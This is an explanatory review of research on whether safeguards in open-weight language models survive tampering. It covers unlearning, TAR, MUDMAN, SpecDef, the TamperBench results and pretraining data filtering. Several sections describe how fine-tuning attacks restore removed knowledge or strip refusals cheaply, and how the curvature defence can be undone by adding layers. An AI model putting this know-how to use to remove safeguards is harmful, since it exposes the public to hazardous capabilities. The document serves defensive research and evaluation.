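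Xu and colleagues suggest why both size and spread might matter for retraining as well. If unlearning adds a change Eᵢ to the matrix Wᵢ in each layer, the effect on the output is a sum of terms with one changed layer, terms with two, and so on. For small changes, the one-layer terms dominate, and the model's answers may shift while its internal vectors stay nearly the same. When many layers change a lot, the changes compound. As a rough illustration, suppose each of 32 layers amplifies a signal by 1% more than before. Total amplification is then 1.37 times the original, close to the 1.32 from adding the effects. At 10% per layer, it is 21 times the original, compared with 4.2 from adding.

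Their results fit this when one method is applied for longer. After six unlearning requests with gradient ascent at a high learning rate, Yi-6B's accuracy on the forget set was 36.3%, and retraining raised it to 70.5%. After 100 requests, accuracy was zero and hardly rose with retraining. But the lasting damage also affected the retain set. After 100 requests with NPO, followed by retraining, the model remained 21.9 points below its original accuracy on the forget set and 19.9 points below it on the retain set.

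A change can last without being widely spread, however. The method that came closest to targeted, permanent forgetting updated only the most influential weights, and Zhang and colleagues also confined their larger steps to selected parts of the model. The first method moved the model's internal vectors on the forget set about as far as one of the gradient-ascent runs did (11.8 against 11.5), yet retraining fully restored only the gradient-ascent model. The comparison isn't clean, because the researchers retrained the gradient-ascent model on the forget set and the other model on retained data, but it shows that a distance means little without knowing what data was used for retraining.

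Large changes can also fail to remove the knowledge they target. Deeb and Roger's most aggressive RMU run ruined the knowledge it should have kept, but most of the dates it was meant to remove could still be recovered. CIR and MCU left far less to recover by restricting the directions of the change, so what a change acts on seems to matter at least as much as its size.

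## Can safeguards added after pretraining make restoration expensive?

So far, safeguards added after pretraining have made restoration slower but not expensive. In *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026) retrained copies of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model until each scored 60% on WMDP's biology questions. A copy protected by TAR, a defence designed to withstand retraining, needed as few as 66 training steps, while an unprotected copy needed ten. In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) note that even thousands of steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars.

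### The cost of undoing a safeguard

Tamper resistance is the cost of undoing a safeguard for someone who holds the weights. One number can't describe it, because more training usually recovers more of the capability. A curve describes it better:

cost(s) = the least that anyone must spend on changing the model for it to score at least s.

The resources needed to restore a capability can be measured in training steps, tokens of text or money. Most studies count steps, although a step may process a few examples or many. The result also depends on the learning rate, and the definition calls for the rate that requires the fewest resources.

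In *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024) note that there is a limit to how expensive safeguards can make restoration, because anyone willing to spend a significant fraction of the cost of pretraining could train their own model without the safeguard. They also note that overwriting the weights with noise would give strong tamper resistance, so a high restoration cost means little unless the model is still useful.

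Like a footprint, a measured cost is only an upper bound, since a cheaper attack may exist.

### Why a small change can be slow to find

As in the example of the encrypted model, a restoring change can be short and still slow to find. To explain what makes fine-tuning slow, Rosati and colleagues start from a standard result about training with gradients. If the loss is convex (bowl-shaped), the best such method is guaranteed to come within ε of the lowest loss after about

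D × √(2L / ε)

steps. D is the distance from the current weights to the best ones, and L is the curvature, which measures how sharply the gradient changes as the weights move. A small restoring change often means a small D, but it doesn't determine L. Raising the curvature 10,000-fold multiplies the number of steps by 100 without moving the solution any further away. The loss of a language model isn't convex, so the formula is only a guide.

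Once someone has made the change, others can download the result. In the talk *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*, Casper says people have deliberately removed the safeguards from 7,000 open-weight models.

### Training against a simulated attacker

TAR, which Tamirisa and colleagues developed, starts with an ordinary safeguard such as unlearning. It then repeatedly fine-tunes a copy of the model on the forbidden material, as an attacker would, and adjusts the original so that the safeguard survives better in the copy. In symbols, it minimises

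λ₁ × (average of L_safe(attack(θ)) over simulated attacks) + λ₂ × L_keep(θ).

L_safe is low when the safeguard still works after the attack, and L_keep is low when the model still predicts ordinary text well and its internal vectors on that text have changed little. Computing the exact gradient would require tracing each weight's effect through every step of the attack. TAR approximates it by computing the gradient on the attacked copy and applying it directly to the original model.

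The choice of L_safe was crucial. Earlier work had tried to maximize the attacker's loss. When Tamirisa and colleagues did this, the model learned to make the loss explode in the attacker's first few steps, after which the attacker quickly recovered. Training for high entropy worked better and eventually blocked the simulated attacker at every step. Entropy is highest when the model spreads its probability evenly over all possible next tokens. Tamirisa and colleagues tested TAR against up to 26 attackers, many unlike those used in training, and found it far more resistant than earlier methods.

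A cheaper approach replaces the simulated fine-tuning with the worst small nudge to the weights. This is sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), which solves

min over θ of [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ρ of L(θ + δ) ],

where δ is the nudge and ρ limits its size. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey, explains that the unlearning method NPO leaves a model at a sharp minimum, where a small movement of the weights is enough to reverse the unlearning. It reports that NPO with SAM matches TAR's robustness and takes much less computation.

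### Scrambling, masking and layering

Circuit breaking, which Zou and colleagues proposed in 2024, trains the model so that its internal vectors on harmful text no longer point in their original directions, while its vectors on ordinary text stay the same. Later layers then receive nothing they can use to continue a harmful answer. Like RMU, circuit breaking doesn't simulate an attacker during training.

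*Robust LLM Unlearning with MUDMAN* (Sondej, Yang and colleagues, 2025) simulates a fine-tuning attack during unlearning and suggests why this helps. Ordinary unlearning may leave the components that produce a skill intact but inactive, and gradients can't locate inactive components to erase them. Fine-tuning a copy of the model on the forget set reactivates those components, so gradients computed on the copy show which weights to change.

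Their main addition is a mask. If g_u is a weight's gradient for unlearning and g_r is its gradient for keeping other skills, the update uses

g = g_u if g_u and g_r have the same sign, and 0 otherwise.

MUDMAN changes a weight only when the change should harm the unwanted skill and help the model's other skills. It also rescales the unlearning gradients, which otherwise shrink late in the process, and edits only the first matrices of the MLP layers. These matrices can switch a neuron off. The neuron then passes no gradient to the weights on either side of it, which may be why retraining has trouble turning it back on.

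Sondej and colleagues report that MUDMAN outperformed TAR by 40%, mostly because of the mask. They tested models with 14 million to 1 billion weights and used an adapted version of TAR without its initial stage. Every trial used the same amount of retraining, and an automated search chose each method's settings based on the result after that retraining. The comparison therefore covers only one amount of retraining, and it may not apply to attackers who train for longer or in another way.

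Qian, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025), in *Layered Unlearning for Adversarial Relearning*, tackle the problem that Deeb and Roger found, in which retraining on some forgotten facts brings back others. They propose that unlearning installs a single "inhibitor" that suppresses all the facts together, so lifting it for some facts lifts it for all. Layered unlearning tries to install several inhibitors. It divides the forget set into groups, say A, B and C, and works in stages:

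1. Unlearn A while training the model to keep B and C.
2. Unlearn A and B while training it to keep C.
3. Unlearn all three.

Retraining on B should remove the inhibitors from the second and third stages, which cover B, but leave the one that covers only A.

In a toy classifier with two groups, A and B, layered unlearning worked in one direction. Retraining on B brought accuracy on A back to only 30%, compared with 93% after ordinary unlearning, but retraining on A restored B almost completely with either method. Applying RMU in layers to Zephyr-7B gave the same one-way protection, though it was weaker when the researchers retrained the model on ordinary text about the subject instead of questions and answers. Layering therefore helps only if the attacker lacks data from the earliest groups. Casper and colleagues think it is unclear whether obtaining training data is a meaningful obstacle.

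### Making all training slower

Rosati and colleagues also designed SpecDef, a defence that raises the curvature directly. Suppose part of a network multiplies its input by 1, and a developer replaces that weight with two in succession, 0.01 and then 100. The output stays the same, but any change to the first weight now has 100 times the effect on the output. The curvature along that weight depends on the square of the effect, so it is 10,000 times as high. In plain gradient descent, the largest learning rate that keeps training stable falls by the same factor, and this lower rate applies to all the other weights too.

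To make a capability harder to restore, SpecDef multiplies the 25 strongest components of a few chosen matrices by a factor α and adds layers that cancel the effect on the output. When α was 10,000, attempts to retrain an unlearned Llama model on biology broke it within about 13 steps at every learning rate tested. SpecDef itself changed MMLU scores by at most 0.6 points, even with α as high as a billion. But it also blocks harmless fine-tuning, and the researchers acknowledge that someone who recognised the added layers could cancel them.

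They then prove that the weakness is more general. Their first theorem states that, under standard assumptions about a network's inputs and activation functions, a developer can raise the curvature without limit only by changing the weight matrices. The second states that an attacker can reverse the effect by making the model larger. If M is the largest factor by which any matrix amplifies its input, the attacker can spread that amplification over k layers, so that none amplifies by more than

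M^(1/k).

When M is a million and k is 3, this comes to 100. For a model with n layers, the attacker needs at most (k − 1) × n extra layers. Squaring M only doubles the k an attacker needs, so a developer can't make the attack impractical by choosing a larger M.

In a model with 360 million weights, undoing the defence took about four times as many weights when α was 100,000 and ten times as many when it was 10 million. At the higher value, memory use rose from 1.6 to 9.3 GB and each training step took 7.5 seconds instead of 2.7, which is a real but modest burden for a model of this size.

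The theorems cover only defences that work through curvature. The step formula also contains the distance D, but Rosati and colleagues set it aside because a pretrained model is usually already close to a good solution for a new task, and because attempts to increase the distance with gradient ascent have not worked. Siddiqui and colleagues did get more durable unlearning in image classifiers by moving the weights further, though the classifiers lost some accuracy. The theorems don't rule out this approach, or keeping the knowledge out of the model from the start.

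### Trying more than one learning rate

Before testing SpecDef, Rosati and colleagues tested earlier defences at five learning rates. They retrained each protected model for up to 510 steps, stopping early if it scored above 60% on WMDP's biology questions. The table gives percentage scores, averaged over three runs.

| Defence | Score before retraining | Score after retraining at the lowest rate | Fewest steps to pass 60% at any rate |
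|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.2 | 60.7 | 10 |
| RMU | 25.9 | 55.8 | 23 |
| Circuit breaking | 25.1 | 59.5 | 23 |
| NPO | 28.2 | 50.6 | 40 |
| NPO with SAM | 27.5 | 45.6 | 43 |
| TAR | 29.0 | 30.7 | 66 |

With TAR, 510 steps of retraining at the lowest learning rate raised the score by less than two points, but at higher rates the defence failed within 66 to 126 steps. Testing only the lowest rate would have wrongly suggested that TAR was almost perfect. SAM's advantage over plain NPO was five points at the lowest rate but only three steps at the most effective retraining rate. Each of the earlier defences allowed relearning at one or more of the five rates.

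The unprotected model started at 48.2% and passed 60% after ten steps, so some of the rise in every row probably comes from learning the test's format or from new learning rather than from recovered knowledge. This makes the defences look somewhat weaker than they are. Even so, TAR increased the number of steps less than sevenfold, and 66 steps would cost about a dollar or less at the prices Casper and colleagues mention.

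### TamperBench

Those tests concern knowledge. *TAMPERBENCH* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested whether refusal survives tampering in 21 open-weight models, including five defended versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Of the nine kinds of tampering it used, two fine-tune the model on harmless data, as an ordinary developer might; six fine-tune it on harmful data in various forms; and one disturbs the model's internal vectors while it runs.

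The main measure, StrongREJECT, scores how fully, specifically and convincingly a model answers harmful requests, from 0 to 1. The researchers also measured general ability with MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with up to ten options per question. For each model and kind of tampering, they tried 40 settings and kept the most harmful result among those that lowered the MMLU-Pro score by no more than a tenth. Without this limit, tampering can produce models that comply with everything but are too damaged to be very useful. For example, when the limit was ignored, the most harmful result from one kind of tampering lowered Qwen3-8B's MMLU-Pro score from 59% to 18%.

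All 21 models reached a harmfulness score above 0.74 under at least one kind of tampering. Average scores for the six kinds that used harmful data ranged from 0.76 to 0.84. Size gave no protection in smaller experiments, where a model with 32 billion weights reached 0.88 and one with 70 billion reached 0.93.

Only two of the five defended versions of Llama improved on the original at all:

- TAR lowered the worst-case score by 0.12, more than any other defence. But it also lowered the MMLU-Pro score from about 45% to 18% before any tampering. Part of that drop came from ignoring the required answer format, and the rest from wrong answers.
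- CRL, an extension of circuit breaking, lowered the average score after harmless fine-tuning from 0.35 to 0.26. Against deliberate tampering it made almost no difference.

Hossain and colleagues then applied seven defences themselves to three models with about 8 billion weights. TAR again did slightly better than the others, lowering the average harmfulness score under deliberate tampering from 0.85 to 0.79 in Llama-3-8B-Instruct, but it had no effect in the other two models. With four other defences, including CRL, scores stayed within 0.04 of those of the undefended instruction-tuned models. The remaining two reduced Llama's MMLU-Pro score to 7–9%, about the level of guessing, and the tampered models still scored at least 0.70 for harmfulness.

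These results don't show how well unlearning holds up, because refusal depends on a small part of the model and may be easier to remove than unlearning. The tests also didn't include MUDMAN or layered unlearning.

### Do the tests favour the attacker?

Many papers proposing a defence report that it withstands fine-tuning on thousands or tens of thousands of examples. Casper and colleagues find that when other researchers test the same kinds of defence, the best withstand only several hundred steps of fine-tuning. Developers can easily overestimate a defence if they test it against a few fixed attacks, as TAR's result at the lowest learning rate shows.

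But some tests may also be unfair to the defence. In the main TamperBench comparison, the attacker could try 40 settings, while each defence ran once with its default settings. Several of the defences were also designed for weaker attackers. Hossain and colleagues therefore tuned two of them against a weaker attack, with fewer steps and only a small share of harmful data. One of them, Booster, then lowered the harmfulness score of Qwen3-8B from 0.56 to 0.07, but under the full attack the score still rose to at least 0.82 with every tuned defence.

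Comparisons between defences can also mislead if the models start from different scores. Xiao and colleagues therefore compared two methods at points where their accuracy on the forget set was nearly identical. The one with MCU still recovered less after retraining, so its advantage didn't come from a lower starting score.

Counting training steps can also make a safeguard look harder to remove than it is. Rounding and pruning restored unlearned material in some of the earlier experiments without any training. Casper and colleagues note that researchers have not yet tested tamper-resistant methods against deliberate attacks of these kinds.

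Safeguards that only delay restoration may still be useful. Rosati and colleagues distinguish safety, where nobody is trying to remove the safeguard, from security, where somebody is. Ordinary fine-tuning can weaken refusals by accident, and a defence that slows this down is useful even if an expert could defeat it. They also expect a large enough training bill to deter attackers with little skill or money, though not states. This deterrence is less reliable than the protection against accidents because it works only if every attacker has to pay for the training. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that a professional team can remove the safeguards and republish the model for people who couldn't do it themselves.

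### What developers test before release

The effort needed to remove a safeguard matters most for open-weight models, since developers can't withdraw the weights once people have downloaded them. Few developers report measuring this. Casper and colleagues read the documentation for ten of the most downloaded language model families released in 2025. Only the documentation for OpenAI's gpt-oss reported tests of what the model could do after adversarial fine-tuning, and none of the ten mentioned tamper-resistant training. Developers may do work they don't publish.

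*Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 37 families of open-weight models released between the start of 2025 and April 2026. Only one met all four of the paper's proposed evaluation standards, and most met none. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) likewise found no sign in public disclosures that developers comprehensively test the risks of their models with the safeguards removed. The "safety gap" is the difference in dangerous capabilities between a model with and without its safeguards. Tse and colleagues cite evidence that this gap widens as models grow, so tests on small models are a poor substitute for testing the model a developer plans to release.

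Tse and colleagues wrote their framework for Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety organisation, and Z.AI, the developer of the GLM models. They recommend that developers simulate tampering before release and judge a model by what a well-resourced attacker could get out of it. If the remaining risk is too high, a developer can delay publishing the weights or restrict who receives them. Z.AI first let selected security partners test GLM-5.3, then widened access, and published the full weights only after the safety evaluations were complete. Among safeguards in the weights themselves, Tse and colleagues consider tamper-resistant training promising but unproven, and filtering hazardous text out of the pretraining data one of the most durable defences available.

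## Does it work better to keep the capability out of the weights from the start?

Keeping knowledge out of the weights works better than suppressing it later, at least for facts. In one experiment with a small model trained on Wikipedia, reversing unlearning done after training took 13 million tokens of biology text, while teaching biology to a model trained without it took at least 85 million. By a more lenient measure, though, 100,000 tokens were enough to make up for filtered training data. A model that lacks the knowledge can also still use information in its prompt.

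### What a restoring change has to carry

A very small change can be enough to elicit knowledge that a model has but suppresses. If the knowledge is missing, the change has to store it, so the number of parameters needed depends on how much information each one can hold.

Researchers measure how much a model can store by training it on random data, which it can only memorise, and counting the bits it retains. *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) estimates a capacity of about 3.6 bits per parameter for GPT-style models. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites an earlier estimate of 2 bits per parameter, from Allen-Zhu and Li's work with synthetic facts, and gives a range of 2 to 4. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports 0.78 bits per parameter for its own family of small transformers, but that figure is based on the most they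 stored in a limited set of runs, so their real capacity may be higher.

Each synthetic biography in *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (2025) holds about 47.6 bits, not counting the person's name. Storing a hundred thousand of them, or 4.76 million bits, would take about 2.4 million parameters at 2 bits per parameter, or 1.3 million at 3.6. A gate that makes a model decline questions about these people might need only one direction, which is 4,096 numbers in Llama 3 8B, however many people there are. TinyLoRA's 13 numbers might store about 26 bits, or roughly half of one biography.

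This comparison is rough because a model may be able to guess some missing facts from what it already knows, and fine-tuning may not fill its parameters to capacity. Even a large body of taught facts can take up a tiny share of a model's parameters, since 2.4 million is 0.03% of 8 billion. Anyone who wants to restore the knowledge must already have it, which may be the larger obstacle.

### Filtering the training data

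In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested whether filtering the training data could keep a model from learning biology that might help someone make a weapon. They trained several models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens. The first 500 billion were web text, and the last 50 billion, the "annealing" phase, included many more scientific papers and worked instructions.

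Their filter has two stages. The first looks for 6,178 technical terms, which a language model had extracted from relevant papers, and flags any document that contains at least two. The second is a small classifier that reads the flagged documents and decides which to remove. O'Brien and colleagues combined the stages in two main ways:

- The strong filter removes everything that the first stage flags. This came to 8.42% of the documents in the first phase and 9.36% in the annealing phase.
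- The weak filter does the same in the first phase but uses the classifier in the annealing phase, where it removed 4.96%.

On a test set that included web pages, the term list caught 98% of the relevant documents, but only 44% of those it flagged were relevant. Even running both filtering stages on all the data would add only 0.83% to the computation needed for training.

The table gives percentage scores. In the first WMDP-Bio column, the model sees all four options. In the second, it sees only the question and is scored on which answer it assigns the highest probability. Guessing scores about 25% on both.

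| Training data | WMDP-Bio, options shown | WMDP-Bio, options hidden | MMLU | Average of four general tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 43.0 | 36.3 | 44.9 | 56.1 |
| Strong filter | 35.4 | 24.4 | 43.2 | 55.5 |
| Weak filter | 34.0 | 26.8 | 44.8 | 57.9 |

The filtered models scored close to guessing when the options were hidden, but kept half or slightly more of the unfiltered model's lead over guessing when the options were shown. Some of that remaining lead may come from knowledge the filter missed, and some from skill at spotting likely answers. Always choosing the longest option scores 46% on the full WMDP-Bio benchmark, which is a reason to treat any WMDP-Bio score with caution. O'Brien and colleagues had already dropped the questions that three other models could answer from the options alone, but the remaining questions may still contain subtler clues.

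They also checked whether the filtered models scored lower only because they had less practice with multiple-choice questions. Extra practice raised the scores of the weakly filtered model and the unfiltered model by about two points each, so the gap seems to come from missing knowledge.

### Retraining the filtered models

For comparison, O'Brien and colleagues protected the unfiltered model with circuit breaking, which scrambles a model's internal vectors on harmful text. A second version added latent adversarial training, which trains the model to withstand deliberate disturbances of those vectors. Before any tampering, these defences worked about as well as filtering, doing slightly better when the answer options were shown and slightly worse when they were hidden.

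When the researchers fine-tuned the models on ordinary Wikipedia text, the circuit-breaking defences quickly failed, while the filtered models' scores on hazardous biology didn't change. Fine-tuning could bring back knowledge that circuit breaking had suppressed, but the filtered models had little of that knowledge to begin with.

The researchers then fine-tuned the models for 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of relevant biology papers. The test was demanding because the papers included those that experts had used to write the WMDP questions, so the training could teach the answers directly. The filtered models still resisted this training better than the circuit-breaking ones, and O'Brien and colleagues put the advantage over existing post-training defences at more than tenfold. Filtering did worse than circuit breaking against some attacks that involve no retraining, including prompts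 with 16 example questions and answers and, when the answer options were shown, direct changes to the models' internal vectors.

The retraining took about 17 hours on two GPUs, so the need for computing power would not stop a determined attacker. O'Brien and colleagues expect good training data to be the bottleneck, and note that the WMDP datasets and questions cost more than $200,000 to make. But collecting similar papers might cost far less, because that figure includes writing the questions, and the papers came from PubMed, a public database.

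The researchers also tried adding false information about the subject to the annealing data, on the theory that a misinformed model would be harder to teach than an ignorant one. This didn't clearly help, and in some tests it raised the models' scores.

### Confining a subject to chosen weights

A model can still learn from the documents a filter misses. Gradient routing tries to solve this by choosing in advance where the model will store what it learns about a subject. In *Gradient Routing*, Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024) add extra neurons to some layers, train the model so that text on the unwanted subject mainly changes those neurons, and then delete them.

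Cloud and colleagues first tried gradient routing on a model with 28 million weights trained on children's stories, using stories about trees and forests as the forget set. When only some of the forest stories were labelled, gradient routing removed more of the model's ability to predict them than filtering did. They attribute this to "absorption", in which the extra neurons learn to predict forest stories and then also help with the unlabelled ones, leaving less for the other weights to learn. When every forest story was labelled, the ability was hardest to restore by retraining after filtering.

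In a larger test, researchers used a model with 0.7 billion weights and confined 20 virology-related tokens to 80 neurons in each of eight layers. Deleting those neurons damaged the whole model, raising its loss more on general text than on virology text. The researchers repaired the model with general text, then retrained it on two virology documents, repeated over 20 steps. Its loss on other virology text stayed 0.182 above the original level, compared with 0.032 for general text. That retraining was a very weak attack, so the result provides little evidence about durability.

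Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, ran a much longer test with an improved method, Selective GradienT Masking (SGTM). They trained a model with 254 million weights on Wikipedia and tried to remove biology. In every layer they reserved one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 4,096 MLP neurons, which is about 3.1% of the attention weights and 1.6% of the MLP weights. The training depends on the label of each article:

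- If the label is biology, only the reserved weights change.
- If the article is in a sample labelled as other subjects, the model runs with the reserved weights set to zero, so that it learns to work without them.
- Otherwise, training proceeds as usual.

Setting the reserved weights to zero after training removes the subject from the model. The researchers choose in advance which weights this will change, whereas those who deleted Llama's coding region had to search for it in a finished model.

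Shilov and colleagues measured how much knowledge leaks into the other weights by training a smaller model on English and Spanish stories and confining the Spanish to weights they later deleted. They left 144 million tokens of Spanish unlabelled. After the deletion, the model was as good at Spanish as an ordinary model would have been after training on 965,000 tokens of it. Only about 0.7% of the unlabelled text had therefore leaked, whereas all of it would have with filtering. Leakage also fell as the models grew from 8 to 64 million weights.

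Shilov and colleagues then retrained the Wikipedia models on biology until they predicted biology articles as well as a model trained on everything.

| How biology was kept out or removed | Biology tokens needed |
|---|---|
| RMU after ordinary training | 13 million |
| Filtering out biology articles | 85 million |
| Also filtering out medicine, chemistry and environment | 92 million |
| SGTM | 92 million |

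The original Wikipedia training data contained about 137 million tokens of biology. Relearning the subject after filtering or SGTM took more than 60% as much text, while undoing RMU took less than 10%. This would be expected if the filtered and SGTM models had to be taught biology again, while undoing RMU mostly elicited knowledge the model still had. The SGTM model was also slightly worse at general text from the start, and in the later stages it relearned biology at about the same rate as a filtered model with the same disadvantage.

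Newer work tries to confine knowledge of a subject after pretraining. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) describes a method for mixture-of-experts models that trains hazardous knowledge into a few removable experts, while the knowledge is expected to decay in the others. But the attention layers and shared experts stay frozen, so any hazardous knowledge in them would presumably remain after the removable experts are deleted.

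### Copying the behaviour into fresh weights

In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) start with an experiment that separates a model's behavior from the capabilities stored in its weights. They trained one model with 100 million weights on English and Korean, and another on English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to imitate the English-only model's next-token probabilities on both languages until the two behaved almost identically.

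When the researchers retrained both models on Korean, the formerly bilingual model learned it much faster than the English-only model. A third model, which had started from random weights and learned from the same probabilities, learned Korean about as slowly as the English-only model. So even if a model perfectly imitates one that never learned a subject, the subject isn't removed from its weights, and no test of ordinary outputs could have revealed the difference.

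Unlearning may last longer if a developer unlearns the subject in the usual way and then trains a new model, from random weights, to imitate the result (distillation). The new model learns from the old model's outputs, so it doesn't inherit knowledge that remains in the old weights but doesn't show in those outputs. This replaces every parameter, the largest change possible by number of weights. The result also depends on how well the first step worked. In a test that aimed to remove multiplication and division but keep addition and subtraction, the unlearning method RMU did worse than another method at both, and the unlearning in the model distilled from it was less durable.

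Training a new model is expensive, so Lee and colleagues also tried damaging the unlearned model and repairing it by distillation. Their method, UNDO, starts the repair from the weights

θ_damaged = (1 − α)θ_unlearned + αβN,

where N is random noise, β sets its scale and α sets how much of the old model to discard. A larger α made the unlearning more durable but the repair longer. At the strongest setting, the result withstood retraining as well as a model trained from scratch on perfectly filtered data, for 60% to 80% of the computation. This resembles the experiment in which Siddiqui and colleagues added noise to image classifiers and then repaired them.

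The results were less impressive on Gemma-2-2B, an existing model from Google. UNDO made the unlearning of the biology and cybersecurity knowledge tested by WMDP more durable, but it lowered the MMLU score by 4.88% on average, and other methods had a similar trade-off. Lee and colleagues suspect this is because they repaired the model too briefly, using only 0.015% as much text as its pretraining.

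### How much retraining is enough?

Most later experiments on filtering have used smaller models than *Deep Ignorance* did. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, trained models with up to 1.8 billion weights and tried to keep out medical knowledge while preserving biology. They filtered individual tokens instead of whole documents, so that a news story with one medical sentence would lose only that sentence. Their largest token-filtered model predicted medical text no better than an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the computation. With document filtering, the fraction was about 1/30.

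Both kinds of filtering became more effective in larger models. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) reports the same trend in models with up to 3 billion weights. Leaving viral proteins out of the training data worsened predictions for those proteins, especially in the larger models, and did not harm predictions for other proteins.

Retraining gave less encouraging results. In Rathi and Radford's largest models, undoing document filtering took only 1.5 times as many tokens as undoing RMU, although undoing token filtering took 13 times as many. *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) also filtered out medicine and found that a very small amount of text was enough to make up for it. The table shows how many million tokens of medical papers each model had to train on before it predicted such papers as well as an unfiltered model.

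| Model size (millions of weights) | Document filtering | Token filtering | Document filtering, then RMU | Document filtering with suppression during pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.39 |
| 224 | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.47 |
| 521 | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 1.58 |
| 1,030 | 0.10 | 0.23 | 0.15 | 2.09 |

A hundred thousand tokens is roughly the length of one book, which can't contain most of medicine, so the filtered model probably caught up by learning something else. It was retrained on research papers, while the unfiltered model had trained on educational web pages and got no extra training on papers. The filtered model could have matched the unfiltered model's predictions by learning how papers are written, while still knowing less medicine. Deeb and Roger avoided this problem by giving both models the same retraining. In the Wikipedia experiment, the original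 training and the retraining used the same kind of text, and catching up took hundreds of times as many tokens. The experiments differ in other ways too, so testing both models after the same retraining would be a better check.

The last column shows that suppression can add to the protection that filtering gives. After every 50 ordinary training steps, Glarou and Jaggi took one step of gradient ascent on the most medical of the documents they had filtered out. Gradient ascent often ruins a finished model, but here ordinary training continued and could repair the damage to other subjects. In the largest model, these steps multiplied the retraining needed by 20, to 2.09 million tokens, though that is still only 0.01% of the tokens used in pretraining.

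### Cost, durability and nearby knowledge

| | Filtering | Confining and deleting | Distilling after unlearning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra computation | Under 1% of pretraining | About 5% of pretraining | 60–80% of a second pretraining, at the strongest UNDO setting |
| Text that needs labels | All of it | Part of it | About 0.01% |
| Largest language model tested | 6.9 billion weights | 0.7 billion weights | 2 billion weights |
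| Durability against retraining | Far above unlearning in most tests | Equal to strict filtering in one test | Close to perfect filtering in small models |

For a developer training a new model, filtering costs the least and has the strongest evidence. Confinement makes more sense when labels are unreliable, or when the developer wants two versions from one training run, such as a full model for trusted biologists and a reduced one for the public. Distillation suits a model that already exists, especially if the developer already planned to distil it into a smaller one.

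All three methods can damage nearby knowledge. In the Wikipedia experiment, a filter that removed only biology articles left some biology behind in articles on medicine and chemistry, while a filter that removed those articles too made the model worse at both subjects. SGTM removed more biology than either filter for any given loss of related knowledge. Rathi and Radford's token filter preserved more biology than document filtering when both removed the same amount of medical knowledge. The evidence on distillation is more limited. In their arithmetic test, Lee and colleagues aimed to recover at least 95% of the unlearned model's ability to add and subtract without bringing back multiplication and division, but they didn't test subjects as closely related as medicine and biology.

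### What an ignorant model can still do

A model can use a fact it hasn't stored if the prompt supplies it. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology and tested the models with and without a passage that contained the answer. With the passage, both the filtered and unfiltered models did well. Circuit breaking made the models worse at using the passage, so it complements filtering. But every defence they tried, alone or combined, failed when the model was fine-tuned and then given the passage with the questions. Shilov and colleagues expect SGTM to have the same weakness.

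Filtering also seems to work less well on dispositions. O'Brien and colleagues tested 1.7-billion-weight models that another team had trained on data filtered to remove toxic and harmful text. These models resisted harmful fine-tuning only slightly better than unfiltered ones, and they complied with harmful requests more often when the prompt contained examples of harmful answers. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering protects only against behaviour that requires precise knowledge from a small part of the training data. A willingness to answer harmful requests doesn't require such knowledge, so a few examples may be enough to bring it out.

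Another reason broader skills may be hard to filter is that researchers have not yet established which training text leads to which capabilities, as Tse and colleagues point out. A filter can look for papers about a virus, but it is much less clear what it should remove to prevent a model from learning to plan an experiment.
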